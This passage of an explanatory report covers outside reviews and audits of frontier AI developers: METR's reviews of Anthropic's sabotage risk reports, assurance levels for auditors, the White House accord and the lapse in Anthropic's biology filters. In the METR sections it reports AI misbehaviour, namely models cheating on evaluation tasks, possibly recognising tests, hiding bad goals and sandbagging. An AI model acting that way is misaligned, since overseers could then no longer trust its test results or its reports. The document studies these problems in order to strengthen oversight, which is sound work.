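- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Do the reviewers disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

They also judge the redactions by their scope, justification, balance and relevance to any disagreements.

The policy does not require Anthropic to reply to the review or act on it. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

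### The pilot, October 2025

Anthropic piloted outside review before its policy required it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received the report with and without redactions, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

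METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on. It asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability.
- The model had no unusual features, relevant to the risk, that METR didn't know about.
- Nobody had trained the model's written reasoning to look more innocent or readable than it really was.
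- Staff had not seen the model deliberately underperform in tests.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

METR could not publish the answers, but it tried to check them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers and to let METR interview employees who had not yet read them. Anthropic put out a call for volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies but was a very weak check on the whole company's answers.

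Asking for details turned out to be more useful. METR followed up on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring;
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model;
- how Anthropic calculated the growth in computing between models;
- how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning;
- whether any employee had reported a concern about the risk report or the documents behind it.

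Anthropic had first answered that training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. This mattered because the report relied partly on reading that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down certain thoughts, their absence is weaker evidence that the model doesn't have them. Anthropic revised parts of the report. Nobody outside the company could have found the mistake from the public version.

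On whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage risk. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have bad tendencies that didn't show in its written reasoning, and might recognise tests without saying so. METR thought this unlikely and did not think it led to significant risk, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

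METR also accepted the redactions. They were fairly small, Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. But METR's conclusion depended on some removed material about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise it. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR, without the figures.

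### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a considerably stronger model. METR again saw the unredacted text and could question Anthropic privately. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections.

METR had doubts about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour. Many used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does at work. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that these tests had missed. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though the comparison is rough because the conditions differed. Anthropic's tests might have missed other faults too, so METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very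 unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

The private answers changed METR's view in both directions. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for any that rewarded seeking power had failed on 4% of them, but that staff had then looked at those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. This and other details persuaded METR to downgrade a significant criticism to a minor one.

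Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden harmful tasks. These problems had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. That is a sensible response, because an error that exaggerates the danger is still evidence of poor checking.

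METR considered all five redactions justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also corrected the reasons given for two redactions. Anthropic had labelled one passage intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and had cited only public safety for another when operational security was also a reason. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

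Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms in a second version of the review. It published both versions and recommended the first.

### The survey on automated research, May 2026

METR's May review covered the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. That argument rested mainly on the same 16-person survey, but this time METR saw the survey questions.

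The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given "modest" improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which METR considered too coarse to give much assurance.

The framing may also have encouraged sceptical answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out. A label above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these minor problems, but both would tend to make the model look less capable.

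Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but five had initially answered differently. Three had thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

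That may be true, and METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more danger. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worried employees.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer. In a survey this small, the change from 16 to 15 hardly affects the statistics. The bigger problem is that the word "none" hid both the missing answer and the five original answers, although Anthropic had disclosed those five in the model's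 system card.

METR also doubted that employees could judge the question well. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI changes their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a new model guessed what that model might do with better tools.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. If a model wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress might still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought the assumption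 was probably right but lacked the expertise to examine it closely.

The updated version of the review rates the steps separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
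| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR doubted the step that led to the last claim but could still agree with the claim because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

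METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of its research.

Anthropic's corrections were narrower. METR expected the company to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. METR removed those two criticisms from the updated review. The corrections would make the report more accurate but would not fix the coarse question or the gap in the argument.

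### SecureBio and biological weapons

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has since published a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites it as a model for what outsiders should do at every major release. An assessor would receive all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk.

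The Mythos 5.1 review relied only on public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. But it found that this conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. It also questioned a biological design task in which human participants seemed to have two to ten times the model's resources. A bigger computing budget might have raised the model's score.

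The reviewers made these useful criticisms without special access, but they could not ask what the specialists had written or rerun the task with more computing power. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no similar outside check on chemical and biological weapons before release.

### Writing a useful review

The May review is the best model for other reviewers because it separates whether the conclusion is true from whether the report gives good enough reasons to believe it. This matters because a company that reaches the right conclusion by a poor method may reach a wrong one next time.

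METR's labels partly undo this separation. METR calls a criticism "critical" only if the flaw makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. In May it didn't label any criticism critical, but explained that it probably would have applied the label to some of the problems if it had no outside evidence. A reader who skimmed the labels would think the report was better supported than it was. Reviewers could avoid this by grading a report's support using only the evidence in the report, then giving their own view of the risk.

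They should also show which judgements depend on evidence that the public can't see. METR tries to mark these passages. A reviewer of Heron's biological risk record might set them out like this:

| Claim | Does the record support it? | Does the reviewer agree? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron crossed the threshold | Yes. The whole range of 18 to 36 points is above 15 | Yes | Public results |
| An attack on the filter succeeds at most 1% of the time | No. The 300 attempts were on the old filter, and the 60 on the new one support only 5% | No | Public results |
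| The two partial answers were not usable | Not for a public reader, who can't see them | Yes | Non-public transcripts |
| The overall risk is low but not negligible | Only partly. Most of it comes from theft, and the record has little evidence on how likely that is | Uncertain | Non-public security report |

Anyone can recalculate the first two rows. The public has to trust the reviewer on the third row, though a second reviewer would know exactly which transcripts to ask for.

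Finally, reviewers should publish the first version of their review even if the company fixes the problems. The revised report is a better guide to the model, but the first review shows how many mistakes got past the company's own checks. That matters because most of the company's documents will never have an outside reviewer. In the pilot, METR published only its final review, which had 3 significant and 9 minor criticisms, though a footnote recorded that an earlier draft had 6 and 17. For the March and May 2026 reviews, METR published both versions.

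### Reviews that follow release

The March review took 29 days from receipt of the report to publication, just within the target that Anthropic's policy later set for required reviews. The pilot took 69 days. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report came out 67 and 83 days after the report.

Because the reviews came late, they also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released Opus 4.6. In both March and May, METR was more confident because customers had already used the model without a major incident. Its favourable verdicts therefore do not establish that the release was justified at the time.

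The months without reports are also better evidence for some claims than for others. If a model had automated a whole field of research, people would probably have noticed. Successful sabotage is harder to notice, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened.

A late review can still improve the next report or lead a company to restrict a model already on sale. But if a model could do irreversible harm in its first weeks, reviewers need to finish before launch, even if they can examine only the two or three most important claims.

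### Reviewers whom the company chooses

A company that picks its reviewers could favour lenient ones. Anthropic also had the right to veto the reviews that METR published in March and May 2026, and it had the same right over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR says it never had to change a conclusion. During the March and May reviews, METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if one never appeared. By November, METR described only a right to redact non-public information.

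The May review is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. But METR has agreed with the company's overall rating in the pilot and in its March, May and November reviews. The simplest explanation is that the risks were low. Still, outsiders have not yet seen what happens when a reviewer concludes that a risk is high and the company wants to continue.

Reviewers also depend on what the company tells them. GovAI notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and the pilot shows that even an answer given in good faith can be wrong. Anthropic has started to address this. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish the results. The team can find information for itself, although people who work inside a company for months may come to share some of its assumptions.

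There are few alternatives to METR. Reviewers need technical skill and good security. They also can't have a financial stake in the company or close ties to it, even though it employs many people in their small field. METR lacks expertise in biology and cybersecurity, so no single body can yet review a whole report well. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Until more organisations qualify, other groups can still review what a company publishes, as one did with Mythos 5.1. These groups don't need security clearance, and they can criticise the company bluntly without risking their access, since they have none.

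## Hiring an independent auditor

An auditor checks facts that outside reviewers such as METR mostly have to accept on the company's word. The auditor measures the company against a stated standard, so the company can fail the audit. The auditor also has a contractual right to inspect records and systems and to question staff. An audit should cover the whole company, whereas a risk report covers only what its writers thought relevant.

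Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a company by one of its parts. Heron's auditor could make it in four ways:

- The auditor tests the public version of Heron, while a large customer runs a copy with fewer safeguards in its own data centre.
- The auditor tests Heron in June, and in July the company loosens the filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Heron refuses a dangerous request in an ordinary chat but helps when other software breaks the work into many small steps.
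- The public product is well defended, but the servers that store the weights are not. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies.

In each case every sentence of the audit report could be true, and a reader would still be wrong about the risk.

Reviews and audits overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report as one of the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

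### The four levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The levels help readers judge how much to trust a finding such as "we found no serious problems", which could come from an audit that took three weeks or three years. A high level doesn't mean the finding is favorable, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

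| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs of several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the paperwork; systems nobody mentioned; any deliberate concealment |
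| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also partial access to internals, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
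| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Internals of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

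The cost estimates are very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost Heron's developer 0.05% of its $2 billion annual revenue.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are mainly for finding mistakes, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are also for finding lies. The distinction comes from financial auditing, which has a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026.

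They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to know that the company has shown everything that matters, which is much harder than checking what it has shown. One approach is to account for all the company's computing power, so that a secret training run would show up as unexplained hours on its chips. But the company would have to prove what the chips were doing without revealing its trade secrets. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but they aren't yet efficient enough for practical use at scale.

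Companies can protect their other secrets by screening auditors and dividing the material among them, but that takes a lot of work and may not scale. An auditor also has to keep watching, because someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds. American regulators handle this by stationing their own staff at nuclear plants and the largest banks. METR's team at Anthropic, which has access similar to an employee's, is a step toward this arrangement.

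Brundage and colleagues were expressing a hope more than a forecast when they said that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

### One claim at each level

Suppose Heron's developer claims that "no one outside the security team can copy the model". An auditor could reject this at AAL-1 just by reading Heron's risk record, where the developer concedes that its security would probably not stop a state from stealing the weights. The developer therefore narrows the claim to "no employee outside the 14-person security team can copy Heron's weights".

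At AAL-1, the auditor reads the access policy, interviews the head of security and gets the claim in writing. These steps would show whether the policy gives a second team access, but not whether engineers share passwords. Testing Heron itself would add almost nothing, because an auditor can learn little from the public product about the servers behind it.

At AAL-2, the auditor compares the policy with the actual permissions and logs, and asks engineers what they do when they need access in a hurry. The result depends on how much the auditor checks. Suppose five of the company's 2,000 other staff accounts can read the weights. If the auditor checks 100 accounts at random, they have about a 77% chance of missing all five. A complete list of permissions would reveal them, but it would cover only the servers that the company has told the auditor about. If a researcher left a copy of Heron on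 an old server last year, the auditor may never find out.

At AAL-3 the auditor can search any system for that copy. Continuous monitoring would also show new permissions soon after somebody grants them. But an administrator who can interfere with the monitoring could still carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues give this as an example of a small act that is hard to detect and has big consequences.

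AAL-4 adds records that nobody can alter unnoticed, surprise inspections of the building and rewards for employees who report a theft. Together these might rule out every copying method the auditors know about. The auditors still could not prove that copying is impossible, because there may be methods nobody has discovered.

A company that wants an auditor to confirm a claim should therefore narrow it. "On 28 September, only these 14 accounts could read Heron's weights on these three systems" is less impressive than a broader claim, but an auditor can confirm it at AAL-2.

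### Agreeing the terms

Suppose the developer hires a firm in July 2027 to audit the claim about employees at AAL-2. The contract's scope covers copying by employees and excludes theft by outsiders. The exclusion is legitimate, but a narrow scope lets a company say it has been audited when nobody has examined its worst risk. According to Heron's record, most of the remaining risk comes from theft by a state, so this audit leaves out the most important question about the weights. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would require the auditor to report the exclusion and the reason for it, and would let the auditor adjust the scope if something worrying turned up.

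An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Ordinary information security has mature standards, but protections specific to AI models have received much less outside scrutiny. Most other frontier risks have no detailed, generally accepted standard. Auditors can use the law, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely require a company to write a framework and follow it. An audit against those laws would therefore mostly test whether the company kept its own promises, and a company that promised very little would pass. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply good industry practice as well, and to write down the questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

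The contract should also cover refusals of access. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about that evidence. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify an opinion or decline to give one. Independent mediators could settle disputes quickly, so that a company can't stall until the audit's time runs out. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests or train its models on them, because its next model could then pass by having already seen the tests.

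### Independence and payment

The lead auditor should hold no shares in the company. This is hard to arrange because many of the people who understand frontier models got their experience, and their shares, at a frontier developer. If the developer is private, they may not be able to sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would let people who hold shares do specific technical tasks under someone else's lead, provided they disclose what they own. The same proposal includes a waiting period for anyone moving between the auditor and the company, in either direction.

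They also want firms to keep auditing apart from consulting. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen was partly checking work it had helped to design, and it risked losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fees if it upset Enron.

An auditor can depend too heavily on one client even if it sells that client no consulting. In other industries, concern often starts when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit may be unworkable for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm whose only clients were six developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need either other work or a higher limit.

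The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor that the company chooses and pays knows it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues list other possible funders: insurers, customers in high-stakes industries, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they want progress on this by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the company.

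For the severe risks that frontier reports deal with, a levy seems a more promising way to fund audits than relying on insurers, especially if somebody other than the developer picks the auditor. Insurers have a reason to fund careful audits because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But some have begun excluding AI harms from their policies, and an insurer that won't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to pay for an audit of how likely it is.

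Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. Audit firms usually have far less money than the companies they would examine. If an honest report caused a client's share price to fall, the firm could face a lawsuit it couldn't afford, and that risk might lead firms to avoid the most dangerous systems. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues want for testers could also cover auditors.

### Findings, corrections and the public summary

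Heron's auditor finds that 31 accounts outside the security team can read the weights, and sends the company a draft report. The company shows that four of the accounts belonged to former employees and no longer worked, so the auditor corrects the factual error by changing the number to 27. The company also asks the auditor to call the problem "minor", because its logs show no sign that any of the 27 employees opened the files. The auditor refuses to change its judgement, but prints the objection so that readers can decide for themselves.

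Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the board and the relevant executives get the full report, and so do regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company can publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Heron's might read:

> We examined whether employees outside the security team could copy Heron's weights between 5 July and 1 October 2027. At the company's request, we did not examine theft by outsiders. Our assurance level is AAL-2, and we relied on the company's list of the systems that store weights. The company's claim that no one outside the security team could copy the weights was false on 5 July, when 27 such employees could read them. The company removed their access by 20 August. We checked every account on the listed systems on 28 September and found no others. The company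 considers this minor, because its logs show no sign that any of the 27 opened the files. We disagree, because the logs go back only 90 days. This conclusion expires on 1 October 2028, or as soon as the company stores the weights on a new system, gives another team access, sends a copy to a customer or discovers a theft.

The line about assurance addresses what Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap" in financial auditing. The public tends to think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Without that line, a reader might not realise that a forgotten copy on an unlisted server would make the conclusion wrong.

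The full report should give enough evidence and reasoning for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. It should also recommend fixes. For example, Heron's auditor might advise the company to keep its logs for two years.

### When the conclusion expires

A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but an AI company can change what was audited soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on. The conclusion would lapse, or drop to a lower level, if any of those conditions changed.

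How often the auditor repeats a check would depend on what is being audited. Governance and security practices change fairly slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a separate check. Filters and tools can change at any moment, so only automatic monitoring can keep up with them.

There is no agreed threshold for how big a change has to be to cancel an audit, and one is hard to set. Nobody would pay for an audit that every software update cancelled, but if only a new model cancelled it, the company could weaken Heron's filter and go on advertising the old result. For now, the auditor and the company have to write their own threshold, as Heron's did.

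### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls for:

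1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

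The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. The White House's list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

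Auditors don't have to finish anything by a set date. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no penalty for missing a deadline.

Oddly, the deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. If it hires on the last permitted day, the board committee would meet no more than 31 days later, and even an AAL-1 audit normally takes several weeks. The first meetings will probably review plans and appointments, with few if any audit findings.

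The auditor's job is also vague. Under the September text, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a permanent presence in the company to a few weeks of tests. The article doesn't name any auditors. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and might be able to count one of them as its auditor, since the September text allows for an "evaluator".

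The deadlines still improve on the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised outside testing of their models but no audit of their own controls. If all six companies meet the deadlines, each will have an outside firm under contract by January. The public will learn much more from the contracts' scope and level of assurance than from their existence.

### Annual checks in Illinois and at Anthropic

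Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the beginning of 2027, and the audits start in 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who approves a release and who can access the model weights. It is much too infrequent for filters, because their protection could weaken within weeks of a developer passing an audit.

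The 2028 start gives audit firms time to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI when they wrote. If every developer had needed a demanding audit at once, many of the audits would probably have been bad.

Anthropic's yearly third-party review checks only whether the company followed the main procedures in its own policy. A similar review of Heron's developer could establish whether the board promptly received the risk report and whether outside reviewers got it within the following week. Those questions have definite answers, so the review is cheap and its findings are hard to dispute. But the developer could pass while relying on a useless test of biological risk, because using a bad test doesn't break a procedure. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and inspectors have repeatedly complained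 of auditors who tick boxes and risk missing systemic problems.

### Who sets the standards and checks the auditors?

For now, the administration is leaving standards to the companies, which will meet regularly under the accord to agree them, along with best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, though it leaves room for laws later. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

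Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, and wants rules for the auditors themselves. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

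Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it business and put competitors without accreditation at a disadvantage. Her description of the gap is still correct. She also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor her own industry's assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which, like her firm, could all gain from a bigger market for audits. Almost everyone who knows how to audit an AI company would benefit from more auditing, so it makes more sense to examine their arguments than to look for a neutral expert.

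The companies have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body could pool expertise and apply the same tests to every company. But testing models is a different job from checking auditors, and if the companies controlled the body, someone would have to check its work too.

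Aviation shows the danger of letting a company certify its own products. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests inside the company said they felt undue pressure from management.

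Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would license auditors, inspect their work, sometimes have a second firm repeat an audit, and punish or expel auditors who do poor work. Government would have the final say on its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and the audit industries, and several governments could appoint members so that no single government controlled it.

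They prefer this to government audits, partly because an administration that audited AI companies itself would have a great deal of power over them. That worry is reasonable, since the government has already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for a time. But a private auditor who depends on the company for fees has a conflict of interest, and the new body would help only if it could end an auditor's career, which would probably require legislation. The accounting board's record is also mixed, since its inspectors still find box-ticking more than twenty years after Enron.

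Two measures could help sooner. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations formed in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, which covers who did an evaluation, what they could see, what limits they had on publishing and who paid them. The six companies could require it in the contracts they are about to sign. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for defence or health care unless the developer has passed an audit at a stated level. This wouldn't affect companies that sell nothing to the government, but it would give the others a commercial reason to hire a credible auditor.

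## Incidents, safeguard failures and late or missing reports

A risk report depends on assumptions, some of which will turn out to be false after publication. Suppose Heron's developer rates the biological risk low because a filter blocks dangerous answers, then learns that the filter never ran for some users. The low rating is no longer justified, even if nobody exploited the gap. Directors, regulators and customers will keep relying on it until the company corrects it.

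### What to do when an assumption fails

On 2 August 2027, an engineer discovers that Heron's filter has not run in one data centre since the launch on 15 June. The developer promised in its risk record to suspend all biology answers on the same day if the filter failed for more than an hour, so it does that immediately. It then works through seven steps:

1. Detect the failure properly, which includes writing down who first noticed it and when. Legal deadlines can start before anyone has confirmed the problem.
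2. Preserve the records. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, those from launch day will disappear on 13 September.
3. Tell those affected. After a break-in, that means the organisation whose systems the model entered, which can't protect itself until it knows.
4. Tell the regulator. A filter failure that hurts nobody probably doesn't count as a reportable incident in California or New York, but the EU's AI Office should get an updated Model Report.
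5. Reassess the risk rating without the safeguard, for today and for every earlier date on which the company relied on it.
6. Publish the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change, and mark the old report as out of date.
7. Search for similar cases. Whatever stopped the filter in one data centre may have stopped it in others.

A company that finishes searching before it publishes a correction may leave a wrong rating in place for months, but publishing first may mean having to correct itself again. It can usually limit both problems by publishing the confirmed facts quickly and explaining the causes later.

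### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic corrected an earlier rating in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with biology filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers.

According to The Next Web's account of the report, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat models. Anthropic had disclosed 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company in February, but it had not noticed this group, which was roughly five times as large.

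The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the filters and also the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nobody could discover the problem by reading the logs. Fortunately, Anthropic still had the conversations themselves. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

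- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams;
- 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the model on purpose;
- 62 came from neither group.

Staff read all 62 in the last group and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the 378. Finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is compatible with a problem in up to about 9% of the group, or some 35 transcripts. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. A malicious contractor's requests would have looked like part of the job, so these were the transcripts most worth reading in full. A company of Anthropic's size could have read the other 348 fairly quickly.

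Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In February it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely. A company that has missed one large gap should be less confident that there are no others, so this is a good reason to change a rating.

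The correction came late, though. The gap closed in April, but the public could not read about it until August. If Anthropic understood in April what had happened, people relied for about four months on a rating the company had reason to doubt. Anthropic could have attached a short notice to the February report and published the details in August.

In a separate incident on the same platforms in April, a few contractors used models without permission, which Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without biology filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

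### Why the misalignment rating rose

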